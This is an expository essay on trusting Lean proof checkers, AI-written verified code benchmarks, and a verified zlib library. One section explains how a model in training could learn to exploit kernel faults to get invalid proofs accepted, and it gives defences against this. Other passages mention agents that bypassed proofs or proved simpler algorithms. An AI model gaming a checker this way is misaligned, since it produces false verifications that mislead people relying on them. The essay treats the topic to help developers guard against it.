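The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers, gives some idea of how much their errors overlap. In February Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there. By late November it listed 36 entries, in languages from C++ and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, though several are versions of the same program. The site tests each entry on 97 bad proofs. Fifteen entries reject all 97, and others reject most and decline to judge the rest. Nine accept at least one, and six of those nine accept the same bad proof. The six include two pairs of related programs, but this much overlap would still be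 unlikely if the checkers' errors were independent.

Some checkers share errors because they share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for instance, describes a modified copy of nanoda. Programmers who work separately can also get the same difficult rule wrong, or misread the same explanation of it. The bad proof that fooled both Lean's kernel and nanoda in August is more worrying than the Collatz file, which had to combine two unrelated faults. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not have the August fault, so adding it as a third checker would have helped.

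Writing another checker has become much easier, but the result still needs testing. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote one entire entry in a new programming language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the entry as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker wrongly accepts two of the 97.

### When a model looks for the fault

The 1 per cent in that calculation applies to bad proofs that arise by accident, such as through a person's mistake. A model that searches for faults can make many attempts and keep the one that works. If both checkers accept a random bad proof 0.01 per cent of the time, about ten of every 100,000 attempts will succeed. The attempts don't have to be random either, because the source code of the main checkers is public and the model can study it. How far the checkers can be trusted against such a search depends on whether there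 is any bad proof that all of them accept, and on how much effort it takes to find one. The Collatz file showed that such a proof existed for Lean and the older nanoda.

Training can teach a model to exploit a fault in the kernel even if nobody tells it to cheat. Suppose a prover makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 statements and never honestly proves 600 of them. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a fault, the 60,000 attempts at those 600 statements include about six false successes. No other attempt at those statements earns a reward, so training makes the exploit more common. Because the exploit doesn't depend on the mathematics, the model can soon use it on all 1,000 statements. Wen and colleagues' raters created a similar pressure towards answers that merely looked right. Here the pressure would be towards files that the kernel accepts but that aren't valid proofs.

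Rute cites an incident involving the AI developer DeepSeek as a very subtle example of how Lean can be tricked, though he hoped the problem had already been fixed.

Developers can look for exploitable faults in a proof checker with little extra work. They can mix statements that they know to be false, such as 2 + 2 = 5, into the training problems, and any accepted proof of one reveals a fault. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, which gives a similar warning, since an exploit that works on everything will get both a proof and a disproof accepted. Developers can also keep one checker out of training and use it only to approve finished proofs. Training then never rewards the model for exploiting that checker, though an exploit may still work on it if it shares a fault with the checker used in training.

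### Proving that a checker is sound

A proof of a checker's soundness can cover every file the checker might receive. It must show that the program accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its logic, and that those rules never lead to a false statement. *Correct and Complete Type Checking* proves the first part for most of Coq's kernel and assumes the second. The paper describes this as moving from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base, because readers have to trust a much shorter list of logical rules instead of thousands of lines of code.

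Lean's checkers are less completely verified. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean so that he could prove things about it in the same language. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib. Carneiro has proved only parts of it correct, and the Collatz fault was in a part he took from the official design. The checker now rejects all 97 of the arena's bad proofs, but it also rejects seven valid ones, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

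con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, comes with a proof of its soundness. In the arena it rejects 94 of the bad proofs and declines to judge three, and it also declines six valid ones. Declining costs its users some coverage, but never makes them believe something false. As for the official kernel, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* states that no certificate yet exists that it accepts only valid derivations.

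This was easier to achieve for HOL Light because it is small. Candle, cited in *HOL in HOL* (2026), is a verified implementation of HOL Light whose guarantee extends to the machine code that runs. Kumar is one of Candle's four authors.

A soundness proof for a checker also needs checking. This circularity is less serious than it seems, because a proof that people write in good faith is very unlikely to trigger an obscure fault by accident. Checking the soundness proof in a different proof assistant reduces the problem further. Hales reports in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that the correctness proof of HOL Light's kernel was automatically translated into two other assistants, which verified it again.

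### Sound relative to set theory

con-leche's guarantee is relative to set theory. Proofs of this kind generally begin by translating the checker's logic into statements about sets. Each Lean type becomes a set, and an object of that type becomes a member of the set. A statement is true if its set has a member, and False becomes the empty set. The next step is to show, rule by rule, that Lean's logic never leads from true statements to a false one. No chain of such steps can produce a member of the empty set, so no valid proof of False exists.

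The argument works only if all the sets it uses exist. Lean's types come in an endless series of levels, each containing the one below, and the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are not enough to prove that sets large enough to represent them exist. Carneiro's translation therefore assumes ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. Benjamin Werner had shown that a logic like Lean's can prove this set theory consistent, which means that if either system is free of contradiction, the other is too.

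Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), prove a closer match. Any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in that set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a valid Lean disproof would have meant that a disproof exists in the set theory too. They also discuss verifying a Lean kernel in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, which they describe as a nontrivial endeavor.

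Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. The existence of inaccessible cardinals is an extra assumption that many but not all of them accept.

### Why no such system can prove itself consistent

If Lean's rules never lead to False, Lean itself cannot prove that. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of rules can prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs.

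Call the system T. Gödel constructed a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "T has no proof of G".

1. Suppose T proved G. A machine could check that proof, and T can reproduce the machine's calculation, so T would also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the opposite of G, and T would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G.
2. The reasoning in step 1 uses only arithmetic, so T can carry it out too. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then T has no proof of G", which is the same as "if T is consistent, then G".
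3. If T could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two results and prove G. By step 1, a consistent T cannot do that.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that one. People who want a consistency proof have to use a stronger system and then trust that one. Hales describes how HOL Light was proved sound in this way, using HOL Light itself with an added axiom that a very large infinite set exists. *HOL in HOL* likewise uses a set-theoretic universe to prove the consistency of a logic that includes an axiom of infinity.

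Some theorems require less trust in Lean than others. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that a Lean proof of a statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test" can be trusted as long as Lean is consistent. If some number failed, a finite calculation would show it, and Lean could prove that result, contradicting the original proof. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form, and so is a claim that a program never reaches a forbidden state. The Collatz conjecture doesn't have this form as it stands, because if a starting number's sequence grew forever, no finite calculation would establish that it never reaches 1. To accept a proof or disproof of Collatz, readers have to trust that Lean's rules are sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

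### Weaker than advertised, but repairable

The events of summer 2026 showed that a kernel's acceptance is weaker evidence than many descriptions of Lean imply. Running both the recommended tool and an independent checker was not enough to reject the Collatz file if the independent checker was a week out of date. The August fault is harder to excuse because it let an invalid proof past an up-to-date version of nanoda. The list includes only the eight faults that people had found, and there may be others.

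De Moura drew a more reassuring conclusion from the July episode. He wrote that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a separate fault in each program, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. In October he told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that mathematicians are right to ask whether Lean has bugs, and that community members had checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built.

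His case is strongest on what happens after someone discovers a flaw. Gopinathan could reduce the disproof to a few lines that anyone could run, and the developers could identify the missing check within an hour. A corrected kernel then rejects that trick every time. It can also recheck everything the old kernel accepted. By the arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker takes about one. The arena's collection of bad proofs has grown from 49 to 97, so developers of new checkers can test them against mistakes others have already made.

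Human raters can't be repaired in this way. If a fluent argument with invented statistics persuades one rater, a developer can warn the next rater about it but can't remove raters' susceptibility to such arguments. Rechecking the old verdicts means paying people to read everything again, and those people will have much the same weaknesses. A faulty kernel can be repaired, which is a good reason to prefer it to a rater for judging long technical work, provided that people keep looking for faults and don't treat acceptance by one program as final.

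How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. If a mathematician wrote it in good faith, checking it with one up-to-date kernel is probably enough, because honest mistakes seldom trigger an obscure bug. If it came from a prover that trained for weeks against a kernel, it should be exported and checked against a statement the prover could not edit, using at least one checker that was not used in the training, preferably one with a soundness proof. These precautions don't help if the statement itself is wrong.

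## The vericoding benchmark: programs written to a human specification

Few programs come with a vetted formal statement like that of the Riemann Hypothesis, so someone has to write one. In vericoding, a person writes the specification, and a language model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, contrast this with vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes code that may have bugs. They tested nine models on thousands of small tasks. Together, the models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. By late 2026, a single model could solve nearly all of a selection of the Lean tasks, and the best agent could complete more than half of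 a set of multi-file projects.

### How to prove something about a loop

Proofs about programs often use a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

This means that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true.

Code without loops is fairly easy to handle, because a tool can work out the effect of each instruction in turn. A loop may run any number of times, so its proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. If the loop repeats its body S for as long as a test B is true, the invariant I has to meet three conditions:

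1. I is true when the program reaches the loop.
2. Each pass preserves I, or in Hoare's notation, {I and B} S {I}.
3. When the loop stops, I and the fact that B is now false together imply the postcondition.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program finds the largest element of an array:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
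  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

In a vericoding task, the person supplies the first four lines and the model writes the rest. The `requires` line is the precondition that the array isn't empty. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element is larger than m and that m is in the array. Without the last `ensures` line, a program could return any sufficiently large number.

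The three `invariant` lines together state that m is the largest of the first i elements. This is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first element. Each pass compares m with the next element, keeps the larger and adds 1 to i, so this stays true. The loop stops when i equals the array's length. The first i elements are then the whole array, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

A poorly chosen invariant fails one of the conditions. "m is the largest element of the whole array" would imply the postcondition, but it is usually false at the start. "i is at least 1" is true at the start and every pass preserves it, but it doesn't constrain m, so it cannot establish the postcondition.

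Dafny turns each condition into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether certain logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values for which the invariant holds before the pass and fails after it. Suppose a[i] is larger than m, so that the new m is a[i]. A counterexample would need an element among the first i + 1 that is larger than a[i]. That element can't be a[i], and every earlier element is at most the old m, which is smaller than a[i]. The solver finds that no counterexample exists, and neither the person nor the model has to write out this argument. Dafny also checks that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. The loop must end because a.Length − i falls by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0.

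This convenience enlarges the trusted base. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the MIT physicist who co-wrote the benchmark paper, Tegmark (2025) says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. That may be true for a very simple logic, but Lean's kernel is much longer, and Dafny has no small kernel, so its users have to trust the translation into formulas, the solver and the compiler. Donaldson regards compiler faults as particularly insidious in a verified language, because they make the running program wrong even though the source code is correct, and neither code review nor the proof reveals the problem.

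### The 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and kept 10,868 after removing those that failed to compile or had other defects. Some came from earlier collections of verified programs. Others began as programming exercises or as documentation for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The researchers also wrote 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography depends on. Language models translated many specifications from one language to another and wrote the first formal version of some. The benchmark therefore only partly matches the aim of vericoding, in which a person writes the specification.

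Each model received a specification with gaps for the program and proof. If the verifier rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, for up to five attempts, or ten on the large-number tasks. The model could fill only the marked gaps, so it couldn't weaken the specification. A script rejected commands such as Lean's `sorry` and Dafny's `assume`, which make the checker accept a claim without proof. In Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the researchers also used ghost functions, which can appear in proofs but not in the running program. This partly prevented models from copying a definition from the specification and submitting it as the program.

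| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tegmark quotes the right-hand column in his talk without mentioning that it combines nine models. The combined figure has some practical meaning, because a user could run all nine and use the verifier to find any program with a valid proof. Without verification, the user would have no reliable way to choose among the nine candidates. But running nine models costs more than running one.

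Bursuc and colleagues read a small random sample of the successful answers. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of the sample the model proved something other than what the original task intended. The researchers point out that these are still valid vericoding tasks. That is true for measuring models' skill at proof, but a customer who wanted the original program could not rely on these proofs.

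### Why Dafny is easier, and by how much

Dafny's solver fills in many small steps that a Lean proof has to supply. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They add that a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals throughout, whereas the models saw them only after each of five attempts.

Verus uses a solver too, but it verifies Rust programs, whose ordinary integers have a fixed size. A Dafny program can add any two integers, but a Verus program that adds two 64-bit integers needs a proof that the sum fits in 64 bits, because otherwise it could overflow. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models have had fewer Verus examples to learn from.

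The three success rates don't measure only these differences, because the tasks also differ. A quarter of the main Lean tasks came from NumPy documentation and used a new Lean feature that few models had been trained on. The nine models together solved only 7.6 per cent of these NumPy tasks. Without them, the Lean rate would be about 33 per cent. The researchers had also set aside 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, and including them would raise the rate to about 36 per cent.

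*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the languages more fairly, using expert-written specifications with the same meaning in all three. They cover 77 textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting or finding the shortest route through a network. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with fewer attempts at repair, solved 42.9 per cent in Dafny and 11.7 per cent in both Verus and Lean. Dafny's advantage is evidently real, but how Verus and Lean compare depends on the model. Even this comparison slightly favours Dafny and Verus, since identical specifications can be awkward in Lean.

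These rates are lower partly because Zhao and colleagues used harder algorithms. They also had a language model check whether each verified program used the algorithm the task asked for. In Dafny, this check reduced Gemini's score from 55.8 to 40.3 per cent. Some rejected answers bypassed the proof. Others proved a simpler algorithm correct under the same specification, which would be possible, for example, with bubble sort if the task asked for merge sort.

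### Proving code that already exists

An easier task is to give the model a finished program with its specification and ask only for the proof. The usual test is DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs from which researchers have removed the invariants and other hints to the solver. In June 2024 the best result was 68 per cent, by Claude 3 Opus. Tegmark says the rate rose to 96 per cent in a year, but that figure again combines several models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89 per cent, a like-for-like gain of 21 points. That is still fast progress, and it left little room for further improvement on this test.

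### Small programs in 2026

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) returned to 423 of the Lean tasks, choosing three groups with relatively reliable specifications. He first ran the 2025 procedure on a newer model, GPT-5.4, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent, barely more than the 22.5 per cent GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks a year earlier.

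Yao then let the model reason before answering, search Mathlib and see its previous attempts. It solved 60.3 per cent of the tasks with ten calls per task and 95.0 per cent with fifty. The run with ten calls cost about 15 cents per task, assuming ideal reuse of text the model had already processed. The 2025 figures therefore underestimated what models could do in Lean with better tools and more attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning alone, because Yao made all these changes together.

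The size and quality of these tasks limit what a score of 95 per cent can show. Typical solutions in the benchmark have fewer than 100 lines. Almost half of Yao's tasks come from Verina, an earlier Lean collection, and Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by the company Harmonic that 10 per cent of Verina's specifications contain errors.

A verified program can also be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers compiled the 52 programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests, only 6 passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Compiling to Python probably accounts for some of the slowness, but the specifications also put no limit on running time, so the system could use whatever algorithm was easiest to prove correct.

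### Whole repositories

Software companies mostly work on repositories, collections of files in which one function depends on many others. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories about compilers, programming languages, cryptographic protocols and similar subjects. The model had to supply only the proof. On average, a theorem depended, directly or through other definitions, on about 38 items elsewhere in its project, compared with 3 in Verina and none in the Putnam mathematics problems. Models succeeded less often when the chains of dependence were longer.

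Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 34.8 per cent when given as much of the repository as it could take in. It solved 41.0 per cent when the researchers gave it only the relevant definitions and lemmas, which they had identified from the original proofs, so finding the right material was only part of the difficulty. Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover trained on mathematics, solved about 5 per cent, which fits the weak results that Klingner and colleagues found for specialized provers on unfamiliar definitions.

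Later in the year, general coding agents solved almost all of a 100-task subset of this test. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 of the tasks without special tools, for between $0.68 and $1.57 per task. Lwin works for the company whose proof tool the paper presents, but had little reason to exaggerate these results because the agents did not use that tool. Between 82 and 89 of the proofs met a stricter rule that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Others relied on lemmas in the repositories that had unfinished proofs or used calculations outside the kernel.

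The subset is much easier than the full test because it also gives the model the lemmas that precede the theorem in the same file. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65 per cent of the subset with those lemmas and 41 per cent without them. Lwin did not run the other 400 tasks. *SeVerus* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests for Verus, because they measure proof-writing in projects where people have already developed the supporting lemmas, which a developer starting a new project does not have. The paper introduces a test, based on six Verus projects, that varies how much of this supporting material an agent receives.

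*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to real vericoding. Its 43 repositories contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Ye, Lou and colleagues adapted 13 of the repositories from verified projects in other languages and 30 from Python libraries, and reviewed every specification by hand. An agent had 90 minutes to write all the functions in a repository and prove all its specifications.

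| Agent's model | Repositories completed, of 43 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, very high reasoning effort | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, very high reasoning effort | 2 |

The leading agent proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 63 per cent of the repositories. An average repository has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of success, the agent would complete about one repository in 5,000. It did far better because its failures were concentrated in some repositories, where the unproved specifications often depended on the same missing invariant. In banking software, for example, many specifications might depend on no account appearing twice in the ledger, and an agent that never tries to prove this will fail on all of them.

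Successful agents spent most of their effort on shared lemmas of this kind. Agents generally settled on a program early and kept writing proofs until time ran out, even when changing the program would have made the proof easier. But in five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to work with the original code. Ye and colleagues consider these substitutions correct, and they do meet the specifications, but an engineer who needed the faster algorithm would have to ask for it.

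Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method finds specifications that contradict themselves or the code, but it can't find one that merely omits something important.

Lwin tested agents that used newer models than those Ye and colleagues tested, so it may already be possible to do better than 27 of 43. On the best current evidence, models can usually verify a small function, often prove a theorem in an existing project, and complete a new multi-file project roughly half to two-thirds of the time if it is small enough for a test like Vero.

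### The price of a proof

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each of its 8,700 lines of C, according to *Prediction*, a blog post by computer scientist Kleppmann (2025). CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed about five lines of proof for each line of code, compared with nineteen for seL4.

Donaldson recounts that after the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, verifying it again took about a person-year. He also cites a study of large proof projects suggesting that proof length grows with the square of statement length. A statement ten times as long would then need about a hundred times as much proof, so the one-dollar price of a benchmark theorem is a poor basis for estimating what it would cost to verify an operating system.

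Kleppmann argues that most developers skip verification because bugs are expected to cost less than proofs. In effect, a developer should verify a program if

expected loss from the bugs a proof would prevent > cost of specification + cost of proof + cost of upkeep

An example with invented numbers shows how cheaper proofs could change the decision whether to verify a program. Suppose a 10,000-line program has bugs likely to cost $500,000. Verifying it at seL4's rate would take 5,000 working days, or $4 million at $800 a day, so the developer accepts the bugs. If a model can write and maintain the proof for $50,000, and the specification costs $150,000, the total falls to $200,000 and verification becomes worthwhile.

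This assumes that the developer pays for the bugs. Kleppmann points out that users often bear the cost instead. If users would lose $400,000 of the $500,000, the developer would save only $100,000 by spending $200,000 on verification. Even a free proof would not make verification worthwhile for the developer, because the specification alone costs more than $100,000. Some developers may therefore not use even cheap proofs unless liability rules or customers push them to.

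### Is verification becoming ordinary?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering in the foreseeable future. He expected that within a few years models would write proofs without expert guidance, and that the main obstacle would then be cultural, because engineers would have to realize that the methods had become practical.

The 2026 results support his claim about cost. Yao and Lwin measured costs of cents or a few dollars for proofs that would once have needed a specialist. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, completed a sizeable proof with a model's help. He thinks the leading models of late 2025 were markedly better than earlier ones, and reports that formalizing results in Lean or Rocq is becoming routine among researchers in his field.

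Larger projects still need human help. With GPT-6 Astra, Lwin produced a 28,600-line Lean development about the calculus of constructions, a logic closely related to Lean's own. It passed an independent checker, but a human operator gave strategic guidance and helped the system recover from technical failures. For now, this matches Kleppmann's description of 2025, when an expert had to guide the process.

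Evidence about everyday use is weaker, because none of these tests measures how many companies verify their software. Tegmark's group is working on the messaging app Signal, and a British government agency, ARIA, is funding teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. Donaldson's own ARIA project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. These are ambitious research projects, and they don't show that an ordinary software team would find verification worthwhile. Donaldson writes only that such work "might soon become mainstream".

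Companies that already use verification have found problems that remain even when proofs are easy to produce. SMT solvers use rules of thumb to decide which cases of a "for every" statement to try, so a harmless edit such as renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Donaldson reports that Amazon Web Services identified this instability as an obstacle to adopting Dafny, and that it delayed some releases of the company's verified authorization software. A coding agent could repair many of these failures, and there is growing evidence that models are good at this. Someone still has to pay for the computing time and connect the verifier to the languages, libraries and build systems that a company uses.

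Writing the specification is likely to remain the largest part of the human work. Kleppmann expects it to be much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he is surely right for a task like `Largest`, whose specification takes three lines. Larger systems need people who can notice a missing condition, and Donaldson expects AI assistance to produce fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to get by. The errors in the benchmarks are another reason for caution, since verification researchers wrote or reviewed many of those specifications. When a new program replaces an old one, engineers can avoid some of this work by using the old program as the specification.

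## A verified compression library and a verified translation

A vast number of programs use the C library zlib to compress data. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura reported in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that an AI had rewritten zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct. Anyone who replaces zlib can check the replacement against the old program, its tests and a published standard for the format, which is more than is usually available.

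Kim Morrison, a research software engineer at Lean FRO, ran the experiment with Claude, giving it little guidance and no special tools. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and theorems about it came next. When de Moura wrote, a faster version and a proof that it was equivalent to the readable one were still in progress. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and about 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April.

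With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than a gibibyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. De Moura describes the size limit as a by-product of the proof. Claude had capped the number of steps in the calculation, and the size limit guarantees that the cap is high enough.

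By May, the version of the theorem that CC quotes had replaced the gibibyte with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. This limit helps protect against zip bombs, small files that expand until they exhaust a computer's memory. But the theorem guarantees only that the limit never blocks data that fits within it, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy the theorem.

*An Implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak, 2018) had already presented verified DEFLATE code, written by hand for a doctoral thesis. The 2026 work was new because a general-purpose model wrote both the program and the proofs.

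### A compressor that compresses nothing

These two functions also satisfy the theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both return their input unchanged, so the round trip returns the original data and the proof is one word. The theorem even holds without a size limit.

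The specification can't also require the output to always be smaller than the input, because no lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened them all would have to give two files the same output, and no decompressor could then recover both. Requiring the output to follow the zlib format wouldn't guarantee any compression, because the format allows uncompressed data in a suitable wrapper. Compression is useful because typical files get smaller, and engineers can establish that by measuring some of them.

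The format matters more for correctness. Suppose a compressor and its decompressor both swap the same two codes. The round trip still works, but neither program can exchange files with the rest of the world. To exclude this, someone has to define formally when a file s is a valid encoding of data d, and then require three things:

1. The output of compress(d) is always a valid encoding of d.
2. If s is a valid encoding of d, then decompress(s) returns d.
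3. If s is not a valid encoding of anything, then decompress(s) returns an error.

The round-trip theorem follows from the first two. The second also covers files written by other compressors, which are most of the files a decompressor receives, and the third covers damaged and malicious files. The evidence that the Lean library can read other programs' files includes its passing zlib's test suite. No test suite can confirm that the two libraries behave equivalently, although De Moura writes that this one did.

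### 105 million test runs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. The tester removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent running the attack might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find one fault in Lean's runtime and one in a part of the library that had no proofs.

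The runtime is the supporting code, written in C++, that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, it allocated n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Numbers in this calculation wrap round to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If a program needed to store 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wrapped round to 23. The runtime therefore allocated 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then.

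The other fault was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file's header specified, without checking the number, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` tool first compares the listed size with the file's real size. The library's proofs covered compression and decompression, but no theorem covered the archive code.

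The tester compares this with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but did find some in its unverified front end. Both results suggest that proofs work where people apply them. For the Lean library, though, the clean result is probably due as much to the language as to the round-trip theorem. Lean is designed to prevent a program from reading past the end of an array, even if no one has proved a theorem about the program's output. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, so the clean result is weaker evidence that the library decompresses every file correctly.

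### Where a software proof stops

The round-trip theorem is about mathematical functions in Lean's logic, but a user runs machine code on a physical computer. Several things between those functions and the running code can fail even though the theorem is true.

| Outside the theorem | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code computes a different function from the Lean source. |
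| Runtime | It reserves 23 bytes for a much larger array. |
| Operating system and hardware | The disk or memory returns a wrong byte. |
| Running time | A small file takes hours to decompress. |
| Memory use | The program runs out of memory before it finishes. |

The theorems don't cover running time or memory use, because two functions are equal in Lean if they always return the same result, however long each takes. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of writing a decompressor in Lean, describes how a small edit can make a program drastically slower. Lean changes an array in place if nothing else in the program refers to it, and otherwise copies it, so an edit that leaves a second reference somewhere can add a lot of copying. Copying a million-byte array once for each byte would move a trillion bytes, yet every theorem about the program's output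 would still hold. Even without such a mistake, the programmer's decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool.

An engineer can extend the proof to some of these layers. De Moura notes that proving that a program's running time doesn't reveal a secret key requires describing the program at a lower level, where timing and memory layout are visible. CC describes a project, evm-asm, whose users don't have to trust a compiler. It implements the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, directly in processor instructions, and proves in Lean that those instructions do what they should. By May, AI agents had produced about 1.8 million lines of Lean for it, with proofs for more than 50 of the virtual machine's operations. Users still have to trust that the Lean description of the processor matches the chip.

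This is not yet easy to do for arbitrary code. ImperialViolet's programmer tried to prove hand-optimized machine instructions equivalent to Lean functions, mostly with the help of language models. The approach worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor the models could get it to work for larger ones.

### Translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean

Claude's zlib needed theorems written specifically for that library. For a translation, a program can write the theorem, because the requirement is always that the new version be equivalent to the old one. The start-up Theorem did this in February 2026 to translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports the results for all 1,276 statements in the book, which include definitions of programs and data as well as theorems. The models translated what each theorem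 claims but not its proof.

For each statement, the process had five steps:

1. A conventional program called rocq-dove read the Rocq source and generated the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. A language model wrote a Lean translation.
3. Another program imported the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions were in one system and a proof could compare them.
4. The model wrote a Rocq proof that the imported version was equivalent to the original.
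5. A grader checked that the proof was valid, that it proved the generated theorem and that it used no unapproved assumptions. If it failed, the model tried again.

The difficult part was to define "equivalent" once and for all. Two data types count as equivalent if there are conversions in both directions that undo each other. A translated function has to turn equivalent inputs into equivalent outputs. If "to" converts the original numbers into the imported ones, the translation f′ of a function f must satisfy

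to(f(n)) = f′(to(n)) for every n

A function that doubles a number can't be translated as one that adds 2, because the results differ when n is 1.

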